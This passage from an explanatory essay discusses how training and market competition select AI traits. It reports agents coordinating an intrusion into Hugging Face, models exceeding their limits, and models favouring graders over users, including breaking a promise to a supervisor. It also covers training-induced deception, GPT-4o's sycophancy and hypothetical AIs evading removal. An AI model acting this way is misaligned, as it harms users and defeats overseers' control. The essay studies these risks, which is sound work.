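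The model also bears on how developers should build rules into AIs. One method is to give the task and the rule fixed weights and let the AI add them up. A valuable enough task will then outweigh the rule, however heavy its weight, even in situations where people never approve of breaking the rule. Another method is to let the AI learn from what people reward, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization. With enough experience, such an AI comes to make the trade-offs that people reward, but later training can undo this. An AI that counts its experiences, and has seen people reward obedience 90 times and task completion 10 times, breaks the rule 10% of the time. If it then trains in a test environment that rewards only task completion, it breaks the rule 25% of the time after 20 rounds and 50% after 80. Ten times as much experience with people would make it ten times slower to change,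 but an AI that forgets old experience is easier to corrupt. An absolute prohibition can't be unlearned this way and suits cases where a single violation would be disastrous, but it is harmful if the rule turns out to be wrong.

Some of this depends on the strong assumptions that outcomes are all or nothing and that every copy faces the same conditions. Relaxing these assumptions can change the best division. The team's experiments used small neural networks, so they don't establish that large language models learn in the same way. The model also has no contracts, so it meets only half of Cowen's request. In this model, though, people's choices drive selection, which they don't in the race models.

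### Selection inside training

Market selection acts only on AIs that have already been through selection in training. Much of that earlier selection now happens through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation describes this process too. The population consists of possible answers, and an answer's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Average fitness is 1, so the equation doesn't need to divide by it. The transmission term is zero for traits that depend only on the answer, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering before and after the training step.

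They tested the equation by training a small language model on multiple-choice sums. The questions came with hints from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, or when training included no hints, the model ignored the wrong hints in the test. Deference to the user spread, though it was never rewarded directly, because it was correlated with correct answers. The Russian geneticist Dmitry Belyaev saw something similar when he bred foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

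The equation matched the measured changes closely, but Soubki and colleagues present it as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. Forecasting also requires knowing how the covariance will change during training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

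Training reinforces a trick for passing one kind of coding test only when that test comes up, but it can, on any task, reinforce a general habit of working out what the grader wants. If developers spread the same amount of training over more kinds of task, each trick gets less reinforcement and the general habit gets just as much. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start, as long as training is varied enough.

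There is some evidence that this happens in real systems. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A model that acts to help its user will usually also do what its grader rewards, so they made the two conflict. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, implying that graders reward one way of writing a loop in code while users or developers prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style shows how strongly the model favors what graders reward over what users or developers prefer.

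This difference tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. It stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. The influence of the grader also grew in tests of honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one. To check the method, the team applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring, and the difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

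*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after similar training, and found no such effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

A model that seeks reward may still behave well while it expects someone to check its work. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that sees how it could fake a passing test but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. Meinke, who worked on both the o3 study and the framework for training pressures, thinks this kind of reward-seeking explains an incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task in separate computing environments. The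 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded such a break-in, so the agents must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. Brennan and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

### Training and the market in one equation

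These results describe selection during training, so they are not direct evidence for Hendrycks's argument about competition. In training, the rivals are possible answers from a single model and a round of selection can take minutes, whereas rival products come from different companies and a round lasts months. Reward-seeking could spread in training even if there were only one AI company. It could also become less common in the market if customers noticed that their AI worked carefully only when it expected a check.

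The Price equation can represent both customers' choices and retraining. Here, each product is an individual, and the trait is the share of its decisions in which it puts the grader before the user. The selection term captures the effect of customers' choices, and the transmission term captures the effect of retraining between releases. If customers dislike the trait, their choices might lower its average by 1 percentage point with each round of releases. But if retraining raises it by 3 points in every product, the average still rises by 2 points a round, even though the market selects against the trait.

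The trait would spread because all the companies trained their models in similar ways, even though customers were choosing well and no company was gaining from it. Neither Hanson nor Hendrycks quite describes this failure. Stricter liability might help by giving developers a reason to look for the trait, but they would also need a way to detect it. Højmark and colleagues' test is an early attempt at one, and a developer who can run it during training doesn't have to wait for customers to find the problem.

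## Who decides which AIs are copied: breeding versus uncontrolled evolution

Wherever researchers have measured selection among AIs, people set it up. Pilgrim and colleagues wrote the payment rules for their simulated markets, and OpenAI's staff chose the tasks and rewards that shaped o3. People did not always like the results, but they decided which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich object to Hendrycks on this basis, agreeing that AIs are under selection but seeing no reason to expect selfish AIs as long as people do the selecting.

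### From "selected" to "selfish"

Their main counterexample is the dog. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies tend to take after their parents, and owners kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them. This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many breeds that are meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and used selection to produce pit bulls. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so knowing that AIs meet them isn't enough to predict which kind of AI will result, because that depends on what the breeders want.

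Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses the minimal definition, which includes dog breeding, to show that AIs are subject to natural selection, but he relies on wild animals, which evolved without anybody choosing the result, to show that it produces selfishness. Hendrycks had noticed the difference between natural and artificial selection, but set it aside in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. His critics agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. Hendrycks would also have to show that selection among AIs is blind, or soon will be, meaning that nobody with foresight is guiding it.

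In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin described a process between deliberate breeding and natural selection. He called it "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed. A good deal of the selection in the AI market is like this. A customer who picks the most agreeable chatbot isn't trying to make future chatbots more flattering, but millions of such choices could have that effect. The dog example is therefore strongest as a reply to Hendrycks when the people selecting know which traits they are selecting for.

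### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich explain what makes selection more or less blind using a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who argues that populations can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, parents pass on their traits accurately, small inherited differences affect how many offspring survive, and improvements build up over many generations. Marginal cases lack some of these features. For example, an empire can grow at its neighbours' expense without reproducing in any clear sense, and most computer viruses copy themselves but never vary.

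One dimension of the framework is fidelity, or how accurately copies resemble their originals. Copying that is too inaccurate loses a useful trait before it can spread, while perfect copying produces nothing new. Animal and plant cells generally make no more than one lasting error per ten billion letters of DNA they copy. Computers can copy a file with no errors, so new kinds of AI come mainly from changes that somebody makes on purpose. Hendrycks doesn't say whether he expects variation among future AIs to come from copying errors or from designers, or whether the changes will be small or large.

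Animals inherit almost everything from their parents, so their lineages stay separate once they branch. AI developers borrow from competitors, read each other's papers and build on models that others have released, so a new model may take as much from its rivals as from its predecessor. Boudry and Friederich think this mixing weakens natural selection somewhat, but it doesn't necessarily make AI evolution safer. Bacteria are a difficult case for their argument, as they partly acknowledge. Bacteria often take genes from unrelated bacteria, which helps them evolve resistance to antibiotics faster because they don't have to wait for the right mutation. The biologist Rob Brooks draws this comparison in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) and suggests that AIs could find useful code on the internet in much the same way.

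Directedness, meaning how far intelligent agents steer the process, is the dimension that matters most to the argument. Agents can steer it by choosing which variants to make or which to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of what to keep more important, and plant breeding shows why. Breeders sometimes irradiate crop plants to cause random mutations, but they still direct the crop's evolution by deciding which of the resulting plants to grow.

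### Domesticated does not mean safe

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test because most choose their own mates. An animal that escapes and breeds without human control has gone feral. Boudry and Friederich classify present AIs as domesticated because people at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by making altered copies of itself and competing with other models.

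AIs count as domesticated if people control which ones are copied, whatever people select them for. An army that selects AIs for killing people efficiently would have fully domesticated AIs. The American Bully XL is a domesticated dog that is dangerous to strangers and sometimes to its owners. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" should not be taken to mean "safe". Their argument rules out only one route to dangerous AI, in which competition produces a drive for survival and dominance that nobody wanted.

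Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by people isn't blind just because developers don't understand how their models work. Breeders knew nothing about DNA for thousands of years and still produced tame animals. They admit that such breeding sometimes went wrong. Some new varieties of potato, for example, turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. Ignorance of the mechanism makes accidents more likely, but it doesn't make breeders prefer aggressive animals.

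Unlike an animal being bred, a capable AI might work out which traits its developers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would do this, but point out that it would have to be selfish already, and Hendrycks's argument was supposed to explain where the selfishness comes from. For selection to be the source, each generation of AIs would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

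This answers the argument about origins but is less reassuring about the danger. Nobody had asked for the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3, yet it tended to increase during a training run that people controlled from start to finish. A model with this trait can mislead a developer who selects by testing, even if it doesn't seek to survive or dominate anyone.

### Selecting parts instead of creatures

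Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that AI development selects anything like an animal. In *The Resource Frame*, published in AI Prospects and revised in January 2026, he argues that developers select parameters (the numbers inside a model), architectures, training procedures and data. They keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about, and training does not reward a model for continuing to exist. Evolution built self-preservation into everything an animal does, because an animal lives or dies as a whole and every one of its ancestors had to survive long enough to reproduce.

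Drexler adds that a half-trained model that performs badly is still the starting point for the next, slightly better version, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing to later generations. Many AI products also have no single self to preserve, because one service may call up dozens of specialised models for a few seconds each. He therefore recommends thinking of AI as a resource that people can organise rather than as a creature.

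Drexler allows for exceptions. Models can imitate people who want to live and gain power, because the human writing they learn from is full of such people. Some designs could also give an AI lasting goals. He thinks these risks depend on particular choices that developers can change. He worries more about AIs that people select for being pleasing, and compares them to social media algorithms that did what their owners selected them to do and harmed their users.

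Drexler's account fits training well but fits the market less well, because customers keep or cancel whole products. That is why Hendrycks expects AIs that are hard to switch off to become more common. Drexler also says that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that some designs stay under control. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks danger is inevitable, but Hendrycks can accept that safe designs exist. He predicts that they will lose to other designs, and an example of a safe design doesn't refute that prediction.

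### Evolvable AI

Drexler says nobody needs to build AIs that look after themselves. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that people might build them anyway. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In what they call the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, AIs spread in an open environment, selection arises from that environment, and human control weakens. These scenarios closely match domesticated and feral AI.

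Breeding is already a common technique. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples, including systems that improve prompts over repeated rounds of variation and selection. In another, AutoML-Zero, short programs evolved from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. The three researchers consider breeding less likely to end in catastrophe than uncontrolled evolution. They acknowledge that self-improving AIs mostly remain in closed test environments and that people still keep them running. Hendrycks thinks market competition already amounts to the dangerous kind of natural selection, whereas the three researchers say only that AI is moving towards it.

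Uncontrolled evolution could become dangerous before AIs are cleverer than people. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Organisms can also cause harm that doesn't benefit them. When bacteria first began to use sunlight and release oxygen, they made much of the planet uninhabitable for existing life.

The paper's title suggests that AI could be a new "major transition" in evolution, like the origin of DNA or of many-celled organisms. Szathmáry developed the concept of major transitions with John Maynard Smith in the 1990s. Brooks, in Open Forum, thinks the paper's analysis of the biology is sound but isn't convinced that such a transition has begun. Complexity and cooperation also increase in ordinary evolution, on a smaller scale. The argument about control doesn't depend on whether AI is a major transition, since rabies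 is dangerous without being one.

### Parasites in a computer's memory

The ecosystem scenario has some experimental support from programs that evolved in computers decades ago. The best-known experiment is Tierra, built by the biologist Thomas Ray. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes writing an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and placing it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Every copy received a share of the processor's time. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs, mostly the oldest ones and those that made the most errors. Copying introduced one random change for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. Ray gave the programs no task or score, and a program became common if it copied itself before the reaper deleted it.

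The memory soon held about 375 programs. Parasites typically began to appear within a few million instructions, which Ray's laptop could execute in less than half an hour. A single altered bit was enough to produce one of them. Each program found its own end by searching for a marker, and the mutation turned a marker partway through the program into a copy of the end marker. A program with this mutation calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45. Its offspring lacked the instructions for copying. But programs in Tierra could run their neighbours' code, although they couldn't overwrite it, so these offspring used a neighbour's copying instructions to reproduce. They did their hosts no direct damage, but they competed with them for memory and usually did better.

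Other programs, 79 instructions long, evolved resistance to this parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite then evolved to get around the resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite tried to use their code, they seized its processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. Programs that could reproduce only in groups evolved after that, followed by cheats that exploited the groups.

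Ray hadn't written theft or cheating into any of the programs, and a program of 45 instructions can't intend anything. Tierra is therefore good evidence that exploitation can evolve quickly and without intelligence when programs copy themselves and no one sets a goal. It is weaker evidence that such programs would exploit people, because the parasites exploited only other programs and never Ray, who had designed their world and could switch it off. In a later system called Avida, researchers kept programs in separate memory spaces and rewarded them for solving logic problems. The Brighter Side reports that conflict between hosts and parasites arose there too and drove the evolution of more complex abilities.

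Ray also says he ran Tierra on a simulated computer because he feared that programs evolving in the code of real machines might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. But he also thought that such code might not evolve at all, because almost any random change stops an ordinary program from working. So he had to invent a language of 32 instructions that could survive mutation. He thought the computer viruses of the time could copy themselves but were unlikely to evolve.

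That obstacle is much smaller for AIs built on language models. A prompt in plain English usually still works after some rewording, and Pilgrim and colleagues reworded prompts to produce new variants for their markets. A language model can also rewrite a program so that the new version runs. An AI that edits code can therefore try changes it predicts will work, whereas Ray's parasites arose by lucky accident.

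### Whether breeders can keep control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with dogs and cattle is falsely reassuring. Farmers bred cows for milk, which doesn't help them escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, developers select AIs for intelligence, which makes them better at deceiving people and escaping control. Thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but breeding AIs for intelligence could make them harder to control.

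Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a wish to dominate doesn't come along with ability. Somebody would have to program it, or it would have to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection. His example is chess computers, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control than before. He is right that ability and inclination are different, but chess is a poor test because a chess program can use its strength only to play chess. An AI that is good at finding flaws in software could use the same skill to get out of the computer it runs on, if it ever had a reason to.

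In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry and a reply from the three researchers. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argued that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour (their "phenotype") and will miss rare, catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports this argument. If an AI does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then use it a million times a day, they can expect ten disasters a day.

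Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always judged animals by their outward traits and knew nothing of their genes. That is true, but breeders' mistakes did less harm. A dog whose bad temper goes unnoticed endangers one family, while a flaw that a developer overlooks is in every copy of the model on the day of release. Past success in breeding animals is therefore limited evidence that people can safely breed AIs by the same method.

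The number of breeders also matters. Anyone can download and modify a model whose developer has released its parameters. The three researchers think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", since a company may select for docility while social media platforms select for holding people's attention and criminals select for skill at attack. Boudry points out that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of people who never coordinated. He thinks varied tastes make AIs less likely to all evolve in the same direction. When someone breeds a harmful AI on purpose, Boudry blames that person's aims, not evolution, just as one would blame a tobacco company for an addictive cigarette.

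Boudry is right that none of this is blind selection, but a criminal's control over an AI protects only the criminal. Breeders' tastes also overlap. Unlike dog owners, who disagree about coats and sizes, nearly everyone who buys an AI agent wants it to be capable and to keep trying when something gets in its way. These traits could spread through the whole population even though the breeders have little else in common.

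Another disagreement is about deception. Müller and colleagues warn that AIs which deceive people gain leverage over them, and might use it to acquire more abilities, including the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation. Boudry thinks today's models only appear to deceive. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver, as when a moth's false eyespots save it from a bird and the genes for eyespots spread. He says that fooling a user, by contrast, has no effect on a chatbot's future copies, and that when a laboratory discovers such behaviour, it retrains the model.

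This claim is too strong. People keep the chatbots that convince them, so a chatbot that only appears useful can spread, as Hendrycks argued. Training can also reinforce an answer that fools a grader. These feedback loops are weaker than the moth's, and a developer can interrupt them, but only after noticing the deception.

The two sides disagree less about policy than about biology. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty does not justify delaying precautions when the possible damage is severe. Boudry objects that the principle fails to account for the harm of doing without a technology. He points out that several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, even though COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and supports a ban on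 releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### What would turn breeding into an ecosystem

Both sides thus want to prevent the ecosystem scenario, so it would help to know how to recognise its approach. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't use the distinction until it comes with something to measure. They propose assessing five properties of a system:

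- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has some way of producing variants, such as rewriting its own code.
- Something selects among the variants, whether test scores, sales or success at evading control.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud computing account.

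Rana and Singh want developers to record each agent's descent and agree in advance on limits, such as barring agents from acquiring cloud computers by themselves. They think regulators should focus less on how capable a model is and more on whether it can "become a lineage".

Tierra had the first four properties but lacked the fifth. Many commercial agents are the other way round. An office assistant may keep memories, write small tools for itself and use a browser, while its owners decide whether to keep it, but it doesn't typically copy itself. Tests have shown that AI systems can do this, though a copy still needs a computer to run on and somebody to pay for it. Copying leads to evolution only if the copies differ in ways that they pass on and that affect which of them last.

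The Hugging Face intrusion shows why these conditions are worth distinguishing. The agents acted outside human control for a time, but nothing suggests that the most successful ones left more descendants than the others. A reader of Boudry's essay argued that the intrusion had erased the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but the agents escaped without evolving. Such an escape can do great damage, though it ends when people shut the agents down.

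If AIs began to reproduce by themselves, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove. Suppose there are 10,000 such AIs, of which ten are good at hiding. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary ones but only 10% of the ones that hide. About 100 ordinary AIs and nine hidden ones remain, so the share that hides has risen from 0.1% to about 8%. A second clean-up leaves about one ordinary AI and eight hidden ones. The two clean-ups have removed more than 99.9% of the population, but most of the survivors can evade the method used. If they multiply before anyone finds a better method, the new population will consist largely of AIs that hide. The three researchers compare this effect to antibiotic resistance and conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be complete.

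Boudry accepts much of this. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he observes that centuries of effort have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. He thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that feral AIs would face domesticated ones that people had set to hunt them. Another reader added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a person than bite, because breeders shaped their ancestors. Feral AIs might likewise start out fairly docile.

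The history of computer viruses is encouraging, but people had to redesign most of those programs by hand. Inherited docility would last only as long as it didn't put the AIs at a disadvantage. Boudry's hunters are probably the better protection, provided people still controlled them, because they could improve as fast as the AIs they hunted.

AIs could also leave the breeder scenario without escaping, if people let them take over the breeding. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, software selects a coding agent from an archive, a language model rewrites it, and the new version joins the archive if it does well enough on standard programming tests. The three researchers think that such systems bring AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry calls it ordinary breeding, since people chose the tests. Boudry and Friederich say that even if AIs chose the tests, this wouldn't be blind evolution, because AIs that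 redesigned themselves would use foresight, perhaps more than people have ever had.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that foresight helps only if it is aimed at the right thing. The paper compares three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth and better-adapted individuals multiply. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, each individual also generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

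The environment is the one from Brennan, Lo and Zhao's model. Suppose, as before, that a lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% obey the rule, but that the agents' own test wrongly aims for an even split. Lo and Zhao measure the cost of a mistake by the growth a lineage loses. If *p* is the right share and *f* the actual one, the loss per generation is

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

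With *p* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.5, this comes to about 0.19, so the lineage has roughly 18% fewer members after each generation than it could have had. Generating more variants brings the agents to the wrong target sooner without reducing the loss, even as their measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, because lineages that behave differently outgrow the mistaken ones, but this can be slow. It would also push the agents towards whatever their environment rewards, which might not be what people want.

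The breeder scenario seems more likely to end through a gradual handover of this kind than through an escape. A handover requires neither a break-in nor a copy that can pay its own running costs. A company would let its AIs propose their successors, then design the tests, then recommend which version to release. Its staff would keep the right to refuse, and the AIs would still count as domesticated by the biologists' test. But the staff would probably approve nearly everything if they couldn't follow the reasons for a recommendation and rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. Counting how often people rejected a version that had scored well would help show how far the handover had gone.

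## What customers, firms and armies select for

As long as people decide which AIs to copy, the traits that spread depend on what those people reward. Cowen expected AIs to evolve to please their users. Other economists have asked whether competition leads sellers to serve their customers. They were mostly writing about ordinary goods, but their answers suggest when a market for AI would work well.

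### Why competition can reward deception

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, both Nobel laureates in economics, argued in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that free markets supply trickery for the same reason they supply bread. Someone will soon take any unusually large profit available. Economists use this reasoning to explain why shops stock what people want, but it applies equally to profits from people's mistakes and weaknesses. Akerlof and Shiller use "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that benefit the seller but not themselves. In a "phishing equilibrium", sellers have already taken every profitable opportunity to do this. *Phools and Their Money*, Econlib's review of the book, quotes its example that if the cinnamon-roll chain Cinnabon hadn't had its idea, someone else would eventually have had a similar one.

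Akerlof gave a more serious example in an interview with the IMF (2015). Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds and other securities by how safe they are, spent almost a century building a reputation for accuracy. At first, the firms that asked for ratings wanted accurate ones and didn't go elsewhere if theirs were low. As finance became more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings began to lose business. Investors still relied on the ratings, so agencies could overrate mortgage-backed securities for years, until the overrating was discovered and prices crashed in 2008. More competition made the ratings worse because the agencies were competing for the approval of the firms they rated rather than the investors who relied on them.

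The economist Alex Tabarrok objected that people disagree, sometimes violently, about which decisions are bad, and that giving in to temptation may be part of a good life. His objection is reasonable for cinnamon rolls but doesn't cover the ratings, since investors wanted accuracy and didn't get it. AI products raise both kinds of case. A chatbot's compliments may be what a user wants, but a user who believes a false report that a job is finished isn't getting what they want.

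Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explained how competition can spread conduct that even the competitors dislike. His examples were child labour, corruption, excessive executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. He assumed that business owners value ethical conduct but choose less of it when their incomes fall, as they would with most other goods. His explanation therefore does not depend on greed, which people usually blame for such conduct.

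Suppose a factory sells shoes for $10 a pair. Each pair costs $9 to make with adult workers and $8 with children, so an owner who refuses to hire children earns $1 a pair instead of $2. If competitors hire children and the price falls to $9.20, refusing still costs the owner $1 a pair but leaves a profit of only 20 cents. If the price falls below $9, the owner must hire children or close. Appeals to conscience therefore work best on firms with profits to spare. Shleifer thought protests could stop Nike from using child labour, because its brand lets it charge more, but would not stop a subcontractor that barely covers its costs.

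His account of corruption is especially relevant to AI. Some officials demand a bribe on top of the full fee, which raises a firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain. Others take a bribe to reduce the tax or tariff that a firm owes. This lowers the firm's costs, so its competitors have to pay bribes too, and neither the firm nor the official has any reason to tell the police. An AI that quietly breaks the law for its owner, as in Hendrycks's story about side-constraints, is like the second kind of bribe, because the owner gains from it and will not report it.

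Shleifer was nevertheless optimistic, because competition makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, both as customers and through their governments. Economic growth took generations to have this effect. He did not expect customers to punish bad conduct quickly enough, because most want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them, and he expected regulators to struggle against practices that cut costs. AI companies may change their products too quickly for such a slow improvement to help. If the gains from AI went mainly to the owners of capital, as Hanson thought possible, most people would also lack the extra income that Shleifer's argument depends on.

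### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training an AI to win customers makes it less honest. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements from the biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to be truthful.

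For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the version that most of the audience chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed with the untrained ones on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misleading claims about products and for disinformation.

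The results for text feedback were as follows. Winning 50% of contests would mean that training had made no difference.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
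| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the deception was minor. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Populist rhetoric also became more common in the campaign statements, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. El and Zou count such rhetoric as harmful, though not everyone would agree.

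The paper's summary makes the link between success and deception look closer than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, deception rose by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The 14% rise is also small in absolute terms, about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked these pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate was exactly the same before and after training, at 2.54%. The tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much better supported, since it appeared in all three checks.

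Deception and success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more persuasive, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales claims and populism increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly rarer.

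People responded much as the simulated customers had. In 925 comparisons, they preferred the trained Llama's product description 520 times, or 56% of the time. But they never received a product, whereas a real customer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about competition for the approval of people who can't check what they read. Much of social media and politics fits that description, but fewer ordinary purchases do. More purchases may come to fit it if people leave their shopping to AI assistants that judge products mainly by the sellers' descriptions.

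### The chatbot that users campaigned to keep

OpenAI had already unintentionally run a version of this experiment on its own customers. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that it flattered them excessively. It praised terrible business ideas and congratulated people for giving up their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

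OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another reward that limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard test results looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it.

Cowen's prediction came true here, though probably not in the way he intended. The model had changed to please people, as measured by their clicks right after an answer. Many people disliked the result when they saw whole conversations that others had posted online. The market corrected the mistake quickly, but the flattery was so crude that users were joking about it, and subtler flattery might have earned the same clicks without the complaints.

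Later events make it harder to say what users wanted. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users were upset, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. In January 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT the following month. Users campaigned again, but without success. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. By then, several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to a relative's suicide.

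GPT-4o stayed in use for an extra six months because people were fond of it. This resembles the self-preservation that Hendrycks expects selection to produce. But OpenAI's staff still decided when to remove the model, against the wishes of its keenest users, so it remained domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Tabarrok thought economists too easily answer questions like whether those users were mistaken. Liking a warm chatbot probably did most of them no harm. If the families' allegations are right, though, the people at greatest risk were badly placed to recognise the danger.

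### Why flying became safer

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence that competition need not make a dangerous technology less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Engineers learned more physics and better methods, governments regulated, and passengers avoided airlines they thought unsafe. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements and damage to its reputation helped bankrupt it. Hendrycks himself accepts that competition can make technologies safer over time.

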